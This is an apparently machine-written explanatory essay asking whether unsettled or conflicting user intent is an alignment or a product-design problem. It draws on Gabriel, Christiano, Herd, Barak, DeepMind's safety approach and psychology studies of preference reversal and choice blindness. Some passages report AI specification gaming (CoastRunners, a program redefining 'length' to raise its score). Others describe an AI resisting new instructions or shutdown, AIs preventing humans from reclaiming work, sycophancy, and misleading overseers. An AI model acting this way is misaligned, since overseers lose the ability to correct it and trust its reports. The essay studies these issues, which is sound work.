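# Is Ill-Formed User Intent an Alignment Problem or a Product-Design Problem?

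## The question and the terms it uses

AI alignment is research on making AI systems pursue what people want or what is good for them. Most of this work assumes that a person wants something definite and that the system may fail to pursue it, perhaps because it misread the request or because its training rewarded the wrong behaviour. Ill-formed intent covers cases where the person has not settled what they want, wants things that conflict, or changes their mind along the way. These cases are common. Jo, De Simone and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Alignment has a Fantasia Problem*, draw on studies of how people use computers to argue that users often work out what they want by trying things with an AI tool. Researchers disagree about whether the resulting failures are alignment problems or product-design problems.

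### Principals, specification and oversight

A principal is the person or group on whose behalf an AI acts and whose instructions it should follow. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell and Carlsmith), which sets out how the AI company Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, names three: Anthropic, the "operators" who build products on its models, and the users of those products. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, publishes a comparable document, the *Model Spec* (2025), which ranks the company's own rules above developers' instructions and developers' instructions above users'. OpenAI revised it in October 2026, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the ranking essentially unchanged. Such a ranking settles whose instruction takes priority when two principals disagree, but it offers much less guidance when a single principal gives an instruction without having decided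 what it should achieve.

Specification means stating what an AI system should do. A developer can do this with a written rulebook, a numerical reward that the system learns to maximise, or a set of examples. A user does it by typing a prompt. Specifying well is hard even for people who know exactly what they want. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the DeepMind philosopher Iason Gabriel describes an agent that researchers trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. It went round in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. The researchers wanted it to finish, but the score was a poor measure of that.

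Oversight means people checking and correcting what an AI does, during training or in use. Askell and Carlsmith want people to be able to understand and correct a model's dispositions and actions, for instance by telling it to stop. They add that supporting oversight does not mean doing whatever an individual user says. A user who reads a draft and sends it back is overseeing an AI in a small way, and so is someone who marks a model's answers during training.

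### How assistants learn to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. This makes it good at continuing a document, but not necessarily at carrying out a request. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with the kind of answer they want, until it gives similar answers to new requests. This step is called supervised fine-tuning.

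In the next stage, the model writes several answers to one request, people mark the ones they prefer, and further training makes answers of that kind more likely. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Jo and colleagues treat it, together with the examples, as the standard way to produce a model that follows instructions. An AI can also rate the answers. InfoQ's *Anthropic Releases Updated Constitution for Claude* (2026) describes how Anthropic uses Claude's constitution to generate example conversations and rankings of responses, which are then used to train new models.

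### An invented example

Suppose the director of a small charity types "plan our new grants programme" to an AI agent, a system that can carry out tasks with many steps on its own. The charity has worked with unemployed young people and with older people who live alone. The director has not decided whether the grants should serve one of these groups or somebody else. Ten minutes later, the agent returns a polished plan with a budget, an application form, a timetable for the first year and eligibility rules that restrict the grants to people under 25. The plan has no obvious errors, and the director, who had set aside a month for the work, is pleased.

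This differs from an ordinary misunderstanding, such as one that OpenAI lists as a risk, in which a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. That user would have answered at once if the assistant had asked whether to delete the files or tidy them, whereas the charity's director would have needed time to think if the agent had asked whom the grants should serve.

### What the plan could be aligned with

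Whether the agent did well depends on the standard for judging its plan. Gabriel distinguishes six possible targets for alignment, mostly with one person and one agent in mind: instructions, expressed intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values.

The plan meets the director's instructions, since the director asked for a plan and got one. Few researchers would stop there. Gabriel reports fairly clear agreement in the technical community that nobody wants agents to take instructions very literally, as happened to King Midas when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold.

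Expressed intentions are what the director meant by the request. The director surely meant the programme to stay within the charity's means and within the law, and the plan can match or miss those intentions. But the director had no intention about who the recipients should be, so the plan has nothing to match on that point. Gabriel touches on this in a footnote citing the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that intentions belong to larger plans that are typically partial, with details that people fill in later as they need them. The agent filled in one of those details itself when it chose the recipients. Whether that was a service or a mistake depends on whether the director meant to hand over that choice along with the paperwork, and the one-line request does not make this clear.

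Revealed preferences are the preferences a person's behaviour shows. Suppose the charity's accounts show most of its money going to young people. The under-25 rule fits that record, but if past funders would pay for nothing else, the record is weak evidence of what the director would choose without that restriction. Gabriel raises the general worries that many different sets of aims can explain the same behaviour and that people's preferences adapt to what they have been able to get. Behaviour is also reliable evidence only about choices people have faced, and the charity has never run a grants programme.

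Informed preferences are what the director would want if rational and well informed. By this standard, the plan fails if a few weeks of talking to local doctors and schools would have led the director to focus on older people living alone instead. This test seems sensible, but nobody can apply it just by reading the plan. It also assumes that those weeks would lead to one particular answer, when a director who met the doctors first could end up with a different programme from one who met the schools first, though both would be well informed.

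Interests, in Gabriel's sense, are what is objectively best for the principal. They are an awkward target for a charity, because its grants are for other people. But the director still has interests, such as having a programme they can defend to the trustees, and Gabriel counts autonomy as part of wellbeing. So a good plan could do badly on this measure because it includes a decision that was the director's to make.

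An agent aligned with values does what it morally ought to do, as the individual or society defines it. Under this target, the claims of possible applicants count directly, so a rule that shuts out everyone over 25 needs a defence in terms of need or fairness, and may lack one regardless of what the director thinks. Gabriel leans towards a target of this kind, in which moral principles leave room for a principal's direction but also limit it. Such a target is vague, and *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) objects that Gabriel's definition of values is hard to put into practice.

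The director's indecision is a problem for an agent that aims at intentions, but an agent that aims only at instructions can ignore it. An agent with any of the other four targets has to get its answer from the director's past conduct, what the director would want if better informed, a theory of wellbeing, or a moral principle. Gabriel anticipated a version of this problem in AI systems so fast that they would have to act "without explicit instructions or well-formed intentions from a human operator". Gabriel describes one vision of alignment in which a principal always supplies coherent direction and the agent only carries it out, and another in which that direction will not be forthcoming and the agent needs a stronger capacity to make moral decisions itself. Gabriel expects direction to be missing because of the systems' speed, whereas the charity's director had plenty of time but did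 not yet have any direction to give.

In practice developers do not commit to one target. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) observes that existing methods rely heavily on people's preferences, which may be underspecified or misinformed, but the written rulebooks combine several targets. Askell and Carlsmith ask Claude to attend to a principal's immediate desires, final goals and unstated standards, and also to the person's right to decide for themselves and their long-term wellbeing. They want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, but they consider it a fault to ask more than necessary on simple tasks. OpenAI organised its October 2026 rulebook around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*). It admits that its models do not yet fully live up to the document. In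 a passage that Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI rejects both a model that follows instructions only literally and one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". It wants the model to help users reflect, without treating a guess about what they will eventually decide as a decision they have already made.

### Three questions in one

The question of whether ill-formed user intent is an alignment problem or a product-design problem combines three others: what a word means, what causes the problem, and who should work on it.

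The question about the word "alignment" is what it should cover. The charity's agent may be aligned if the word means that an AI tries to do what its principal wants, but may not be if it means that people end up with results they would endorse on reflection. No experiment can settle which definition to use. People choose a definition because it is useful, and they can reasonably disagree about what it should be useful for. A narrow definition keeps researchers focused on one problem, while a broad one makes it harder to overlook failures that fall just outside that problem.

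The question about causes is whether the failure came from the model, the interface or the user. Jo and colleagues blame all three. Users prefer quick action to slow planning, misjudge what an AI can do for them, and struggle to put much of what they want into words. Training inclines models to give one complete answer, as if the user's intent were already fixed and coherent. The usual single text box encourages one-shot requests, and a subscription makes every further prompt feel free. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) likewise notes that the rulebook "describes the model, not the entire product", and that features such as memory and custom instructions also matter. Unlike the dispute over the word, this question can be tested. One could pair the same model with a form that first asks whom the grants are for, or pair a differently trained model with the same text box,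 and see which change helps the director more.

Who should research ill-formed intent depends on how much harm it does, whether product teams would deal with it anyway, and what alignment researchers would have to put aside to work on it.

People can combine answers to these questions in almost any way. A researcher who uses "alignment" in the narrow sense might deny that the grants plan is an alignment failure, but still trace it to training and want alignment teams to fix it because they know how to change what training rewards. A designer might use the word broadly, but blame the text box and want the work to stay with product teams. Someone else might consider the plan an alignment failure caused by training, but rank it well below the danger of models that deceive their overseers. Jo and colleagues find causes in the user, the interface and training, but address their proposals to alignment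 research, with interface design in a supporting role.

The two opposing views each combine these answers. One fits Paul Christiano's definition, under which an AI is aligned when it is trying to do what its operator wants it to do. On this view, an agent that makes an honest attempt at the grants plan is aligned, and helping the director decide whom the programme should serve may be valuable but is a job for product designers.

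Jo and colleagues defend the opposing view that an agent is misaligned if it acts on decisions its user has not yet made, even if it follows the request faithfully. On this view, alignment research should therefore train and test models on which parts of a task they carry out and which they leave to the user.

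## Unspoken, unformed, inconsistent and changing intent

The charity's director typed "plan our new grants programme" and left out whom the grants were for. Several states of mind could explain this omission, and each calls for a different response from the agent. We can tell them apart by asking whether the agent would know what to do if it could read the director's mind perfectly. It would then see everything the director wants and believes at that moment, but would not forecast what the director will want later.

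Suppose the director decided last week to help older people who live alone, but forgot to type it. This is unspoken intent, where the user knows what they want but has not said it. A mind reader would know what to do, and an ordinary agent could find out in seconds by asking who the grants are for.

Intent is unformed when the user has not yet settled what they want, as with the director in the original example. A mind reader would find pride in the charity's work with young people, worry about a lonely neighbour and a rough budget, but no decision about who should receive the grants. Asking whom the grants are for is still useful, because it starts the director thinking. But the director may answer just to keep things moving, and the agent cannot easily tell that answer from one the director already had.

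With inconsistent intent, the user's wants conflict, so no action satisfies all of them. Say the director wants to turn away nobody who qualifies, to make each grant at least £1,000, and to spend no more than £50,000. Each want is perfectly clear, but if 400 people qualify, the charity can meet any two of them and not the third. A mind reader who knew the local numbers would find a conflict. (If the director already knew which want to give up first, the intent would only be unspoken.)

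A user's intent can change over time, sometimes because of the interaction itself. On Monday the director firmly wants to help young people, but on Thursday, after visiting a lunch club for pensioners, the director just as firmly wants to help older people. Even a perfect understanding of what the director wanted on Monday would be out of date before the first grant went out. The agent could also cause the change, if the director reads its polished plan for people under 25 and warms to it.

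These conditions apply to particular decisions, so one short request can involve several of them. The director may have an unspoken budget, no view on recipients and two incompatible ideas about deadlines. Unspoken intent does not count as ill-formed, because the user already has a definite intent that a good question can reveal.

A sceptic could argue that people always have a preference and merely struggle to report it. Every vague request would then be a case of unspoken rather than unformed intent, and better questions would be the whole solution. One way to check is to ask people for the same preference in two ways. If they are reporting a preference they already had, the two answers should agree.

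### Choosing one bet and putting a higher price on the other

The psychologists Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, ran this check with gambles. Students first chose between paired bets and later priced each bet separately. One bet in each pair offered a very good chance of a modest win, and the other a poorer chance of a large one.

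Lichtenstein and Slovic also released part of an interview with one student about these two bets:

- Bet A: 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, and 25 in 36 of losing 150.
- Bet B: 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, and 1 in 36 of losing 100.

The bets are worth nearly the same on average. For Bet A, (11 × 1,600 − 25 × 150) / 36 is about 385 points, and for Bet B, (35 × 400 − 1 × 100) / 36 is about 386. The student chose Bet B all three times. But when he named the lowest price at which he would sell each bet, he asked 400 points for Bet B and, in his final answer, 550 for Bet A, the bet he had turned down.

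Lichtenstein then showed the student how his answers could lose him points. If Bet A was worth 550 points to him, he should be willing to buy it for 550. Since he would rather play Bet B, he should then be happy to swap. And since he had priced Bet B at 400, he should gladly sell it for 401. He would end the round with no bet and 149 fewer points, and Lichtenstein could start again. The student laughed and saw the point, but he could not honestly make his answers consistent. Pricing Bet A below 400 would misstate what it was worth to him, and he still would not be happier playing it.

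His account suggests how the conflict arose. He had about a one-in-three chance of winning Bet A, and 550 is about a third of 1,600. Lichtenstein and Slovic think people who price an attractive bet start from the amount they could win and adjust downwards, usually by too little. People who choose between two bets can compare them directly, and the chance of winning then counts for more. Another student said the worth of a bet "changed because it wasn't being compared with something".

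In the first experiment, which used imaginary money, 127 of 173 students put a higher price on the riskier bet every time they had chosen the safer one. Carelessness does not explain this. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips should produce about as many reversals in one direction as in the other, but reversals in the predicted direction made up 42.5% of responses and those in the opposite direction 3.1%. Students who reversed also reported preferences as strong as those of students who did not.

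Real money made little difference. *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) describes an experiment in a Las Vegas casino, where a professional dealer ran the game and customers bet their own cash. When offered pairs of favourable bets, players chose the safer bet 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they later put a higher price on the riskier one.

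So a mind reader looking at the student would have found a firm choice and a sincere price but no single ranking behind them, which makes his intent inconsistent. This mismatch is also good reason to think that he worked out at least one of his answers when asked. The same could happen to the charity's director, who might rank the two groups one way when asked which matters more and the other way when asked how much money each should get.

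Still, Lichtenstein and Slovic had built the pairs to be close in value, with features that favoured different options, so the reversal rates are weak evidence about easier choices. They also declined to call the behaviour irrational, because rough methods save effort and do little harm unless somebody sets out to exploit them. After a smaller experiment with real payouts, the experimenters interviewed 11 students. Nine changed at least one answer once they understood the conflict, although the interviewer pushed them quite hard, and two refused to change anything.

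### Defending a choice one did not make

If people often settle a preference only as they choose, they may hold it only weakly a few seconds later. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) tested this with a card trick in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. The experimenter then handed over the chosen photograph and asked for the reasons, but in three of the 15 rounds secretly handed over the other photograph instead.

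Participants spotted only 46 of 354 swaps, or 13%, when they happened. Counting everyone who mentioned a suspicion afterwards raised the figure to 26% at most. Most people explained a choice they had not made, and some praised features that only the rejected face had. Independent raters found these explanations just as confident, detailed and emotional as the ones people gave for their real choices. Johansson and colleagues named the effect choice blindness.

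Choice blindness occurs with tastes and smells as well as with strangers' faces. In *Magic at the Marketplace*, Hall et al. (2010) had people choose between two jams or two teas, then swapped the contents of the containers before a second taste or sniff. Participants noticed no more than a third of the swaps overall. Even when the jams were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, they noticed no more than half.

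Later work also found low detection rates but complicates the explanation. *Social cues for experimenter incompetence influence choice blindness* (Marchant, Navarrete and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with faces on a screen. Participants reported about 20% of swaps in the first experiment and 14% in the second, even though an on-screen button read "I chose the other card". In the first experiment, the researchers also staged a computer crash and had an actor play the experimenter who came to fix it. When the actor seemed incompetent, 44% of participants reported the next swap, compared with 11% when he seemed competent. The gap had shrunk by the final swap. People apparently trust a competent experimenter over their own memory, or at least do not like to object.

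A more direct challenge comes from *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (2025), in which researchers in Tübingen tested 64 people on a computer, without a card trick. After the session, they told participants that pictures had been swapped and asked them to pick out the affected pairs. Participants identified about two thirds of the swaps they had not mentioned earlier. Their pupils had also widened, a common sign of surprise, at swapped pictures, including ones they did not mention. Some had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, and others that the swaps were part of the experiment. The researchers accept that their findings may not fully apply to the card-trick versions, where people might stay silent for other reasons.

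If they are right, choice blindness is weaker evidence for unformed preferences than it first seemed, because many participants knew what they had chosen. It is still evidence against treating acceptance as proof of intent, as developers do when they train models on people's choices between two answers. Eight of the ten participants who reported nothing during the Tübingen photograph experiment later said they had made up reasons for pictures they had not picked. A director who accepts the under-25 rule and defends it to the trustees may likewise never have wanted it. Johansson and colleagues accepted that people can form specific and detailed intentions, but doubted that they always do so in everyday decisions.

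### Mathematicians and AlphaEvolve

Professional mathematicians working on their own research problems should have a clearer idea of what they want than students judging faces and unfamiliar bets. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Connors et al., 2026) followed 11 mathematicians for three months as they used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which language models repeatedly rewrite a program in search of a higher score. The mathematicians set up more than 2,300 experiments and published several papers from the results.

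AlphaEvolve needs a description of the problem, a simple starting program and a scoring function that rates each new version. The mathematicians who used it rarely got all this right at first, and many did not try to. One "deliberately didn't spend too long trying to think about what I wanted", because it seemed easier to see what the system guessed and then correct it. They typically ran short experiments, checked the results and changed the setup before starting runs that lasted days. Bäuerle and colleagues, who work at DeepMind, call this "intentmaking", which means discovering, framing and refining a problem specification by interacting with an AI system.

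For example, one mathematician was looking for a small set of hyperplanes (flat slices through a space of many dimensions) that would together cut a set of edges. The search had stalled because the score gave no credit for getting close. The mathematician asked about partial scores, and a member of the DeepMind team suggested rewarding five hyperplanes that cut almost all the edges. The mathematician replied that in this problem "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case". They ended up discussing a heavy penalty for each missed edge, so that the system could explore near misses without settling for one.

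This mathematician knew from the start what they hoped to find, but probably had no rule for ranking failed attempts, because nobody had needed one before. Bäuerle and colleagues also report, from earlier work with DeepMind's in-house users, that people typically began with a clear mathematical objective but many unknowns about how to define and approach the problem. So the study is good evidence that experts discover their specifications through use, but weaker evidence that they discover their ultimate goals that way. The charity's director is in a worse position, because the purpose of the programme itself hasn't been decided.

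Some of the trouble came from a score that failed to capture a definite aim, rather than from unformed intent. One program raised its score by redefining what "length" meant for a list. Anyone who knew what the mathematician wanted would have ruled that out immediately. The boat in CoastRunners is another example of this problem.

### Is there a true preference underneath?

Economists faced the same difficulty before AI researchers did. They usually judge a policy by how well it satisfies people's preferences, which is hard when those preferences depend on how a question is asked. A common response is to treat the inconsistencies as mistakes and work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information and perfect self-control. This is called preference purification, and the preferences it produces resemble the informed preferences that Gabriel lists as a possible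 target for alignment.

Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that the method assumes what it needs to find. In one of their examples, students who received a coffee mug and could sell it back valued it at a median of $7.12, while students who could choose between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Both groups had the same options, to leave with a mug or with some cash. The difference looks irrational, but it doesn't show whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low. Similarly, office workers choosing a snack for the following week were more likely to pick an unhealthy one if they chose in the late afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. Infante and colleagues see no obvious fact that makes either the healthy or the unhealthy snack the correct choice.

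An economist can call one of these answers a mistake only by comparing it with a correct one. Infante and colleagues argue that purification supplies the correct answer by picturing each person as a rational agent trapped inside a psychological shell. The inner agent has consistent preferences, but the shell distorts their expression. No psychological theory explains how this agent forms its preferences, and economists just assume that it is rational. If there is no such agent, removing the distortions may leave no preference behind.

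The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends purification, replied that the method needs no inner agent. If someone cares about her health, knows that sugar binges are bad for it, and regrets every one, those attitudes alone seem enough to show that she would skip the binges if she were fully rational. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *On the Econ within*, stood by their criticism but acknowledged that Hausman did not fully endorse the approach they had attacked.

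*The Econ within or the Econ above* gives what is probably the best version of this reply. It describes purified preferences as the ones a person would have if their attitudes were consistent, for instance if they had no contradictory beliefs or circular preferences. Consistency is a standard for judging attitudes, and using it does not require a hidden mechanism in the person that already meets it. Similarly, a garbled sentence can have a correct version even if nothing in the writer's mind has already produced it.

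This answers the charge of bad psychology. But an inconsistent set of preferences, like a garbled sentence, can often be corrected in several ways. The mug owner could become consistent at $3, at $7 or anywhere in between. Purification works when the person's other attitudes favour one correction over the rest, as they do for the woman who regrets her binges. Infante and colleagues accept something similar for household energy, where it is safe to assume that people want to pay less for the same supply. If the charity's director had always insisted on helping whoever has the fewest alternatives, an agent might reasonably infer the recipients from that. But if nothing the director believes or wants favours one group over the other, an agent that claims to have found the director's true preference has made the choice itself.

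### Hard choices

Most philosophers who study hard choices would deny that the director is at fault, or that a more thoughtful person would have had a preference. A choice is hard in their sense when neither option is better and the two are not equal. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (Wang, 2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying at home with his elderly mother. The student found neither course better.

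A small improvement to one option can show that the two are not equal. Suppose the director has no preference between the two programmes, and a donor then offers an extra £500 for the one that helps older people. If the programmes had been equal, the extra money would make the director prefer that one, so if the director still has no preference, they were not equal. Philosophers call such options incommensurable. They violate completeness, a standard axiom of decision theory which requires that, of any two options, either one is better or they are equal.

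Wang argues that this isn't a flaw in the chooser. Sartre's student was not reasoning badly, and his choice was hard because he had to weigh two very different kinds of value. It would have stayed hard even if he had known exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how his mother would fare without him. A minority of philosophers, known as epistemicists, think that choices are hard only because the chooser doesn't know which option is better or whether the two are equal. If they are right, more inquiry could in principle settle the director's question. On the majority view, the director could learn everything about both groups and still have to make up their mind.

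Wang holds that someone can go from having no preference to having one through deliberation, without learning any new facts. Whether the effort is worthwhile depends on the stakes. Choosing between a holiday in Lisbon and one in Barcelona can be hard in this sense, but tossing a coin is a good way to decide, and an agent could reasonably do it for a busy user. It would be much stranger to do that for Sartre's student, and the director's choice of whom to help is closer to the student's choice than to the holiday one. Wang adds that an agent designed to maximise a single score cannot recognise such a case, because any two scores are either equal or one is higher.

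### How common are ill-formed requests?

None of this evidence shows that most everyday requests are unformed. Lichtenstein and Slovic picked their bets to produce reversals, and most choice-blindness experiments use options that people have never seen before and will never need again. People notice changes much more often when they know the options or care about the choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* cites a study in which children choosing between familiar chocolate brands caught about 85% of the swaps, and another in which people caught almost every change to their answers about their own misconduct, such as cheating in an exam.

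The AlphaEvolve study comes closer to real work with AI, but its participants were 11 specialists who chose open research problems and did not have to pay for computing time. Bäuerle and colleagues warn that their focus on one system and one subject limits how far some of their recommendations apply. They also describe ordinary work somewhat inconsistently, writing first that people who use coding agents mostly know what they want and have trouble communicating it, and later that developers rarely start with a fixed specification. In *Intentmaking, Sensemaking, and AI Boundary Objects*, the usability expert Jakob Nielsen extends the findings to advertising campaigns, drug development and app design. He may well be right, but the study has no data on any of these.

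To measure how common ill-formed intent is, researchers would have to sample real requests. They could ask each user what they wanted, wording the question two different ways before the AI replied, and ask again a week later. Consistent answers would suggest settled intent, and answers that conflicted or changed would suggest one of the ill-formed kinds. Many requests would surely show settled intent, since someone asking for a French translation of an email or the boiling point of ethanol usually knows what they want.

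## The view that alignment means trying to do what the principal wants

The view that an honest attempt at the grants plan counts as aligned is based on a definition by Paul Christiano, who was then researching alignment at OpenAI. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”*, Christiano (2018) calls an AI aligned with its operator, H, when it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". He called this property intent alignment in a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan.

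Christiano was not writing about unsettled requests, but his definition supports an argument about them:

1. Alignment is the problem of building powerful AI systems that try to do what their operators want.
2. Trying is a matter of motive, so an AI can try to do what its operator wants and still fail through ignorance or lack of skill.
3. An AI that means well but mishandles an unsettled request fails in this way.
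4. So mishandling such a request in good faith is not an alignment failure.
5. Failures of ignorance and skill are less urgent than failures of motive, and fixing them takes different techniques.
6. So alignment researchers should leave unsettled requests to others, such as product designers.

Christiano supplies the definition, the point about motive and the two reasons in step 5. People add step 3 when they apply the definition to a case like the grants plan. The argument also assumes, although the list leaves this out, that the operator wants something definite enough for an AI to try to do it.

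### Apples and oranges

In Christiano's example, an AI goes to the shop to buy apples because it thinks its operator likes them, but the operator prefers oranges. Christiano still counts the AI as aligned.

The phrase "trying to do what the operator wants" has two readings. On the *de re* reading (Latin for "about the thing"), it means trying to get the specific thing the operator wants, which is oranges, and the AI isn't doing that. On the *de dicto* reading ("about what is said"), it means aiming to do whatever the operator wants. The AI has that aim but is wrong about what the operator wants. Christiano intends the *de dicto* reading.

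If the operator called the shop and asked for oranges instead, an AI that aims to do whatever its operator wants would put the apples back, while one that simply wanted apples would still buy them. A very capable AI of the second kind might also ignore any further calls.

Christiano lists other ways an aligned assistant can go wrong. It might misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or not know that the operator minds a particular side effect. It might even build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. Teaching the assistant everything about its operator would make it a better assistant, but no more aligned.

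Christiano accepts that a broader definition would be defensible, but he prefers the narrow one because the problems it leaves out seem to him much less urgent and probably call for totally different techniques. Whether the first reason still holds is a question about today's research priorities, but his interview with Filan helps explain why he gave it. An operator who gets apples by mistake can just ask again. In the interview, though, Christiano imagines a world with about ten AI workers for every person, doing almost all the important mental work. If those systems are not trying to do what people want, people may have nobody else to give the work to, and the systems could stop them from taking it back.

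*When Actions Go Off-Task*, a 2026 paper on agents that operate a computer, uses a similar definition. It counts an inefficient or unsuccessful action as aligned if the action is a genuine attempt to advance the user's goal and has no unauthorised or undesired consequences. An agent that deletes the wrong file by honest mistake would therefore fail this test, although it could pass Christiano's.

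### When an aligned AI should ask

After defining alignment, Christiano adds that an aligned AI would also try to clarify its operator's preferences in the way the operator wants. For example, it would decide whether to ask if the operator prefers apples or oranges by considering how much the decision matters to the operator, how sure it is of its guess, and how annoying the question would be.

Suppose a second trip to the shop takes 30 minutes and answering a question takes one. If the AI estimates a 20% chance that the operator wants oranges, buying apples without asking wastes six minutes on average, so it should ask. If it estimates only a 2% chance, guessing wastes 36 seconds on average, so it should buy the apples.

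The choice of recipients matters a great deal to the charity's director, a question takes seconds to read, and nothing in the request favours one group, so an agent with the right motive would normally ask. An agent that didn't ask may have misjudged when it was all right to interrupt, which Christiano would consider an honest mistake. But it may instead have cared more about producing an impressive plan than about what the director wanted, in which case it would not be aligned in Christiano's sense.

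In the other passage, Christiano calls the phrase "what H wants" "even more problematic than 'trying'". He holds that the alignment problem includes clarifying what the phrase means, in a form that could guide an AI's behaviour. He says nobody will be able to build an AI that tries to do what its operator wants until someone does this.

This seems to clash with Christiano's wish to keep alignment separate from "understanding what humans want", but the two are consistent if we separate questions of fact from questions of meaning. Whether a particular operator prefers oranges is a question of fact, and an aligned AI may get it wrong. Questions of meaning include what it means for someone to want something, and what an AI should aim at when they have no view. These have to be settled before anyone can say what the AI is trying to do, and Christiano assigns them to alignment research.

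So his definition supports the product-design view less than it first appears to. Someone who accepts it can still say that helping the director decide is a designer's job. But they can't say that alignment research can ignore undecided people, because that research has to work out how an AI should treat them.

Christiano still considers some problems outside the definition important. He told Filan that the AI risks outside alignment that scared him most were those that affect how humanity works out what it wants. If AI made that process go wrong, people would probably be content with the result, and nobody would be left to notice the mistake.

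### Herd's case for following instructions

A simpler target is an AI that carries out its principal's instructions as they were meant. The alignment researcher Seth Herd has argued since 2024 that developers will probably choose this target for the first artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people. Herd thinks it might be wiser not to build AGI yet, but prefers this target to an AI that acts independently on human values.

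One advantage is that nobody has to solve ethics first. The people in charge can also tell the AI to stop, ask it to be honest about its goals, and use its answers to correct it, so they don't need to get everything right on the first attempt, whereas they would with an AI that acted on its own idea of the good and refused correction. Herd also expects the approach to appeal to developers because it leaves them in control.

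Herd models an aligned AI on a good employee. If the boss asks for higher sales of one product, the employee doesn't achieve this by taking customers from another of the company's products. If the boss asks for a new European division, the employee brings back some plans before committing to one, because each would close off different options and the boss will want a say. Herd calls this approach "do what I mean and check".

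By this standard, the charity's agent did well at working out what the director meant and badly at checking. A defender could reply that the plan was only a draft, and that showing someone a draft is a way of checking. That is fair if the agent pointed out that it had chosen the recipients itself. If it only listed the under-25 rule among the other eligibility rules, the director could easily have approved the rule without noticing that there was a choice.

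Herd (2025), in *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target*, is less confident that the approach would be easy and sets out four problems, the first of which concerns changing intent. An AI trained to carry out its latest instruction has a reason to prevent new ones, since they would stop it from finishing the task. If the director asked for a programme for young people on Monday and changed course on Thursday, such an AI would have a reason to resist the change. Herd suggests making the AI care most about its next instruction, but it would then have a reason to avoid being shut down, since that would end the instructions. Herd's answer is a ranked list of standing orders: first shut down if told to, then stay open to new instructions, then do the current task. Herd admits that this feels like a clumsy hack, but notes that current models can already rank several goals fairly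 well.

Herd's second problem is deciding who the principal is. A developer would have to settle what happens if that person dies, how the AI recognises an impostor, and whose instructions it follows when a group disagrees. Users can also trick today's models into following forbidden instructions, and stronger training to obey might make this worse. The third problem is that an obedient AI is only as wise as whoever gives the orders, and the danger grows as more people control such systems. The fourth is that developers also train models to refuse harmful requests and to solve hard problems. An AI that remembers its past reasoning could settle conflicts between these goals in ways nobody predicted. Still, Herd thinks instruction following may be the best realistic option, as a step towards AI that shares human values.

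### Barak's faithful obedience

In *Machines of Faithful Obedience*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2025) equates technical alignment with obedience. He would consider the problem solved if AI systems followed both the words and the intent of their instructions in all situations, and if people could get an accurate account of what the systems had done and why. Such an AI's only goal would be "maximum obedience to our instructions", and it would not need to love humanity.

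Barak adds that it would have to extend people's intent sensibly to new situations. An agent can usually do this. The director never mentioned data protection, but an agent can safely infer that applicants' medical records should not go on the charity's website. It can't do the same for the choice of recipients, because the director has no intent on that point to extend.

Barak's comparison with cryptography fits this gap well. Cryptographers have very reliable tools for encrypting and signing messages, but real systems remain hard to secure, partly because it is difficult to specify what being secure means for them. Barak expects similar challenges with AI. Even if an agent were perfectly obedient, its director would still have to work out what to tell it.

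Obedience causes other problems, even when intent is clear. Barak worries that governments would choose AI systems that never leak evidence of illegal spying, whereas a human employee might. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase it. People who mean no harm can also give orders that defeat their own purposes, so researchers have built formal models of when an AI should defer to them.

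### Misalignment and mistakes at Google DeepMind

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind plans to prevent severe harm from AGI. It groups risks by what would prevent them, which resembles Christiano's point about techniques. In misuse, a user deliberately uses an AI to cause harm. Structural risks arise from many people, organisations or AI systems acting together, with nobody in particular at fault. The other two areas, misalignment and mistakes, are the most relevant to the charity's agent.

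Misalignment means that "the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer". A mistake is a short series of outputs that causes harm the developer did not intend, without the AI knowing that it would. For example, an AI running a power grid makes a mistake if it overloads a line because nobody told it that the line needed maintenance, but it is misaligned if it gives its overseers an answer it knows is wrong.

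Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" very broadly. They count an output as misaligned if it causes harm for an "intrinsic reason" that the developers would not endorse, meaning a reason that lies in the AI or its training. The AI doesn't have to be able to put this reason into words. For example, they count it as misalignment if a model praises an argument because the user likes it, after raters in training preferred answers that agreed with them. But if an AI tells a joke about death to someone at a funeral that nobody told it about, the joke is a mistake, because the reason for the harm lies in the outside world.

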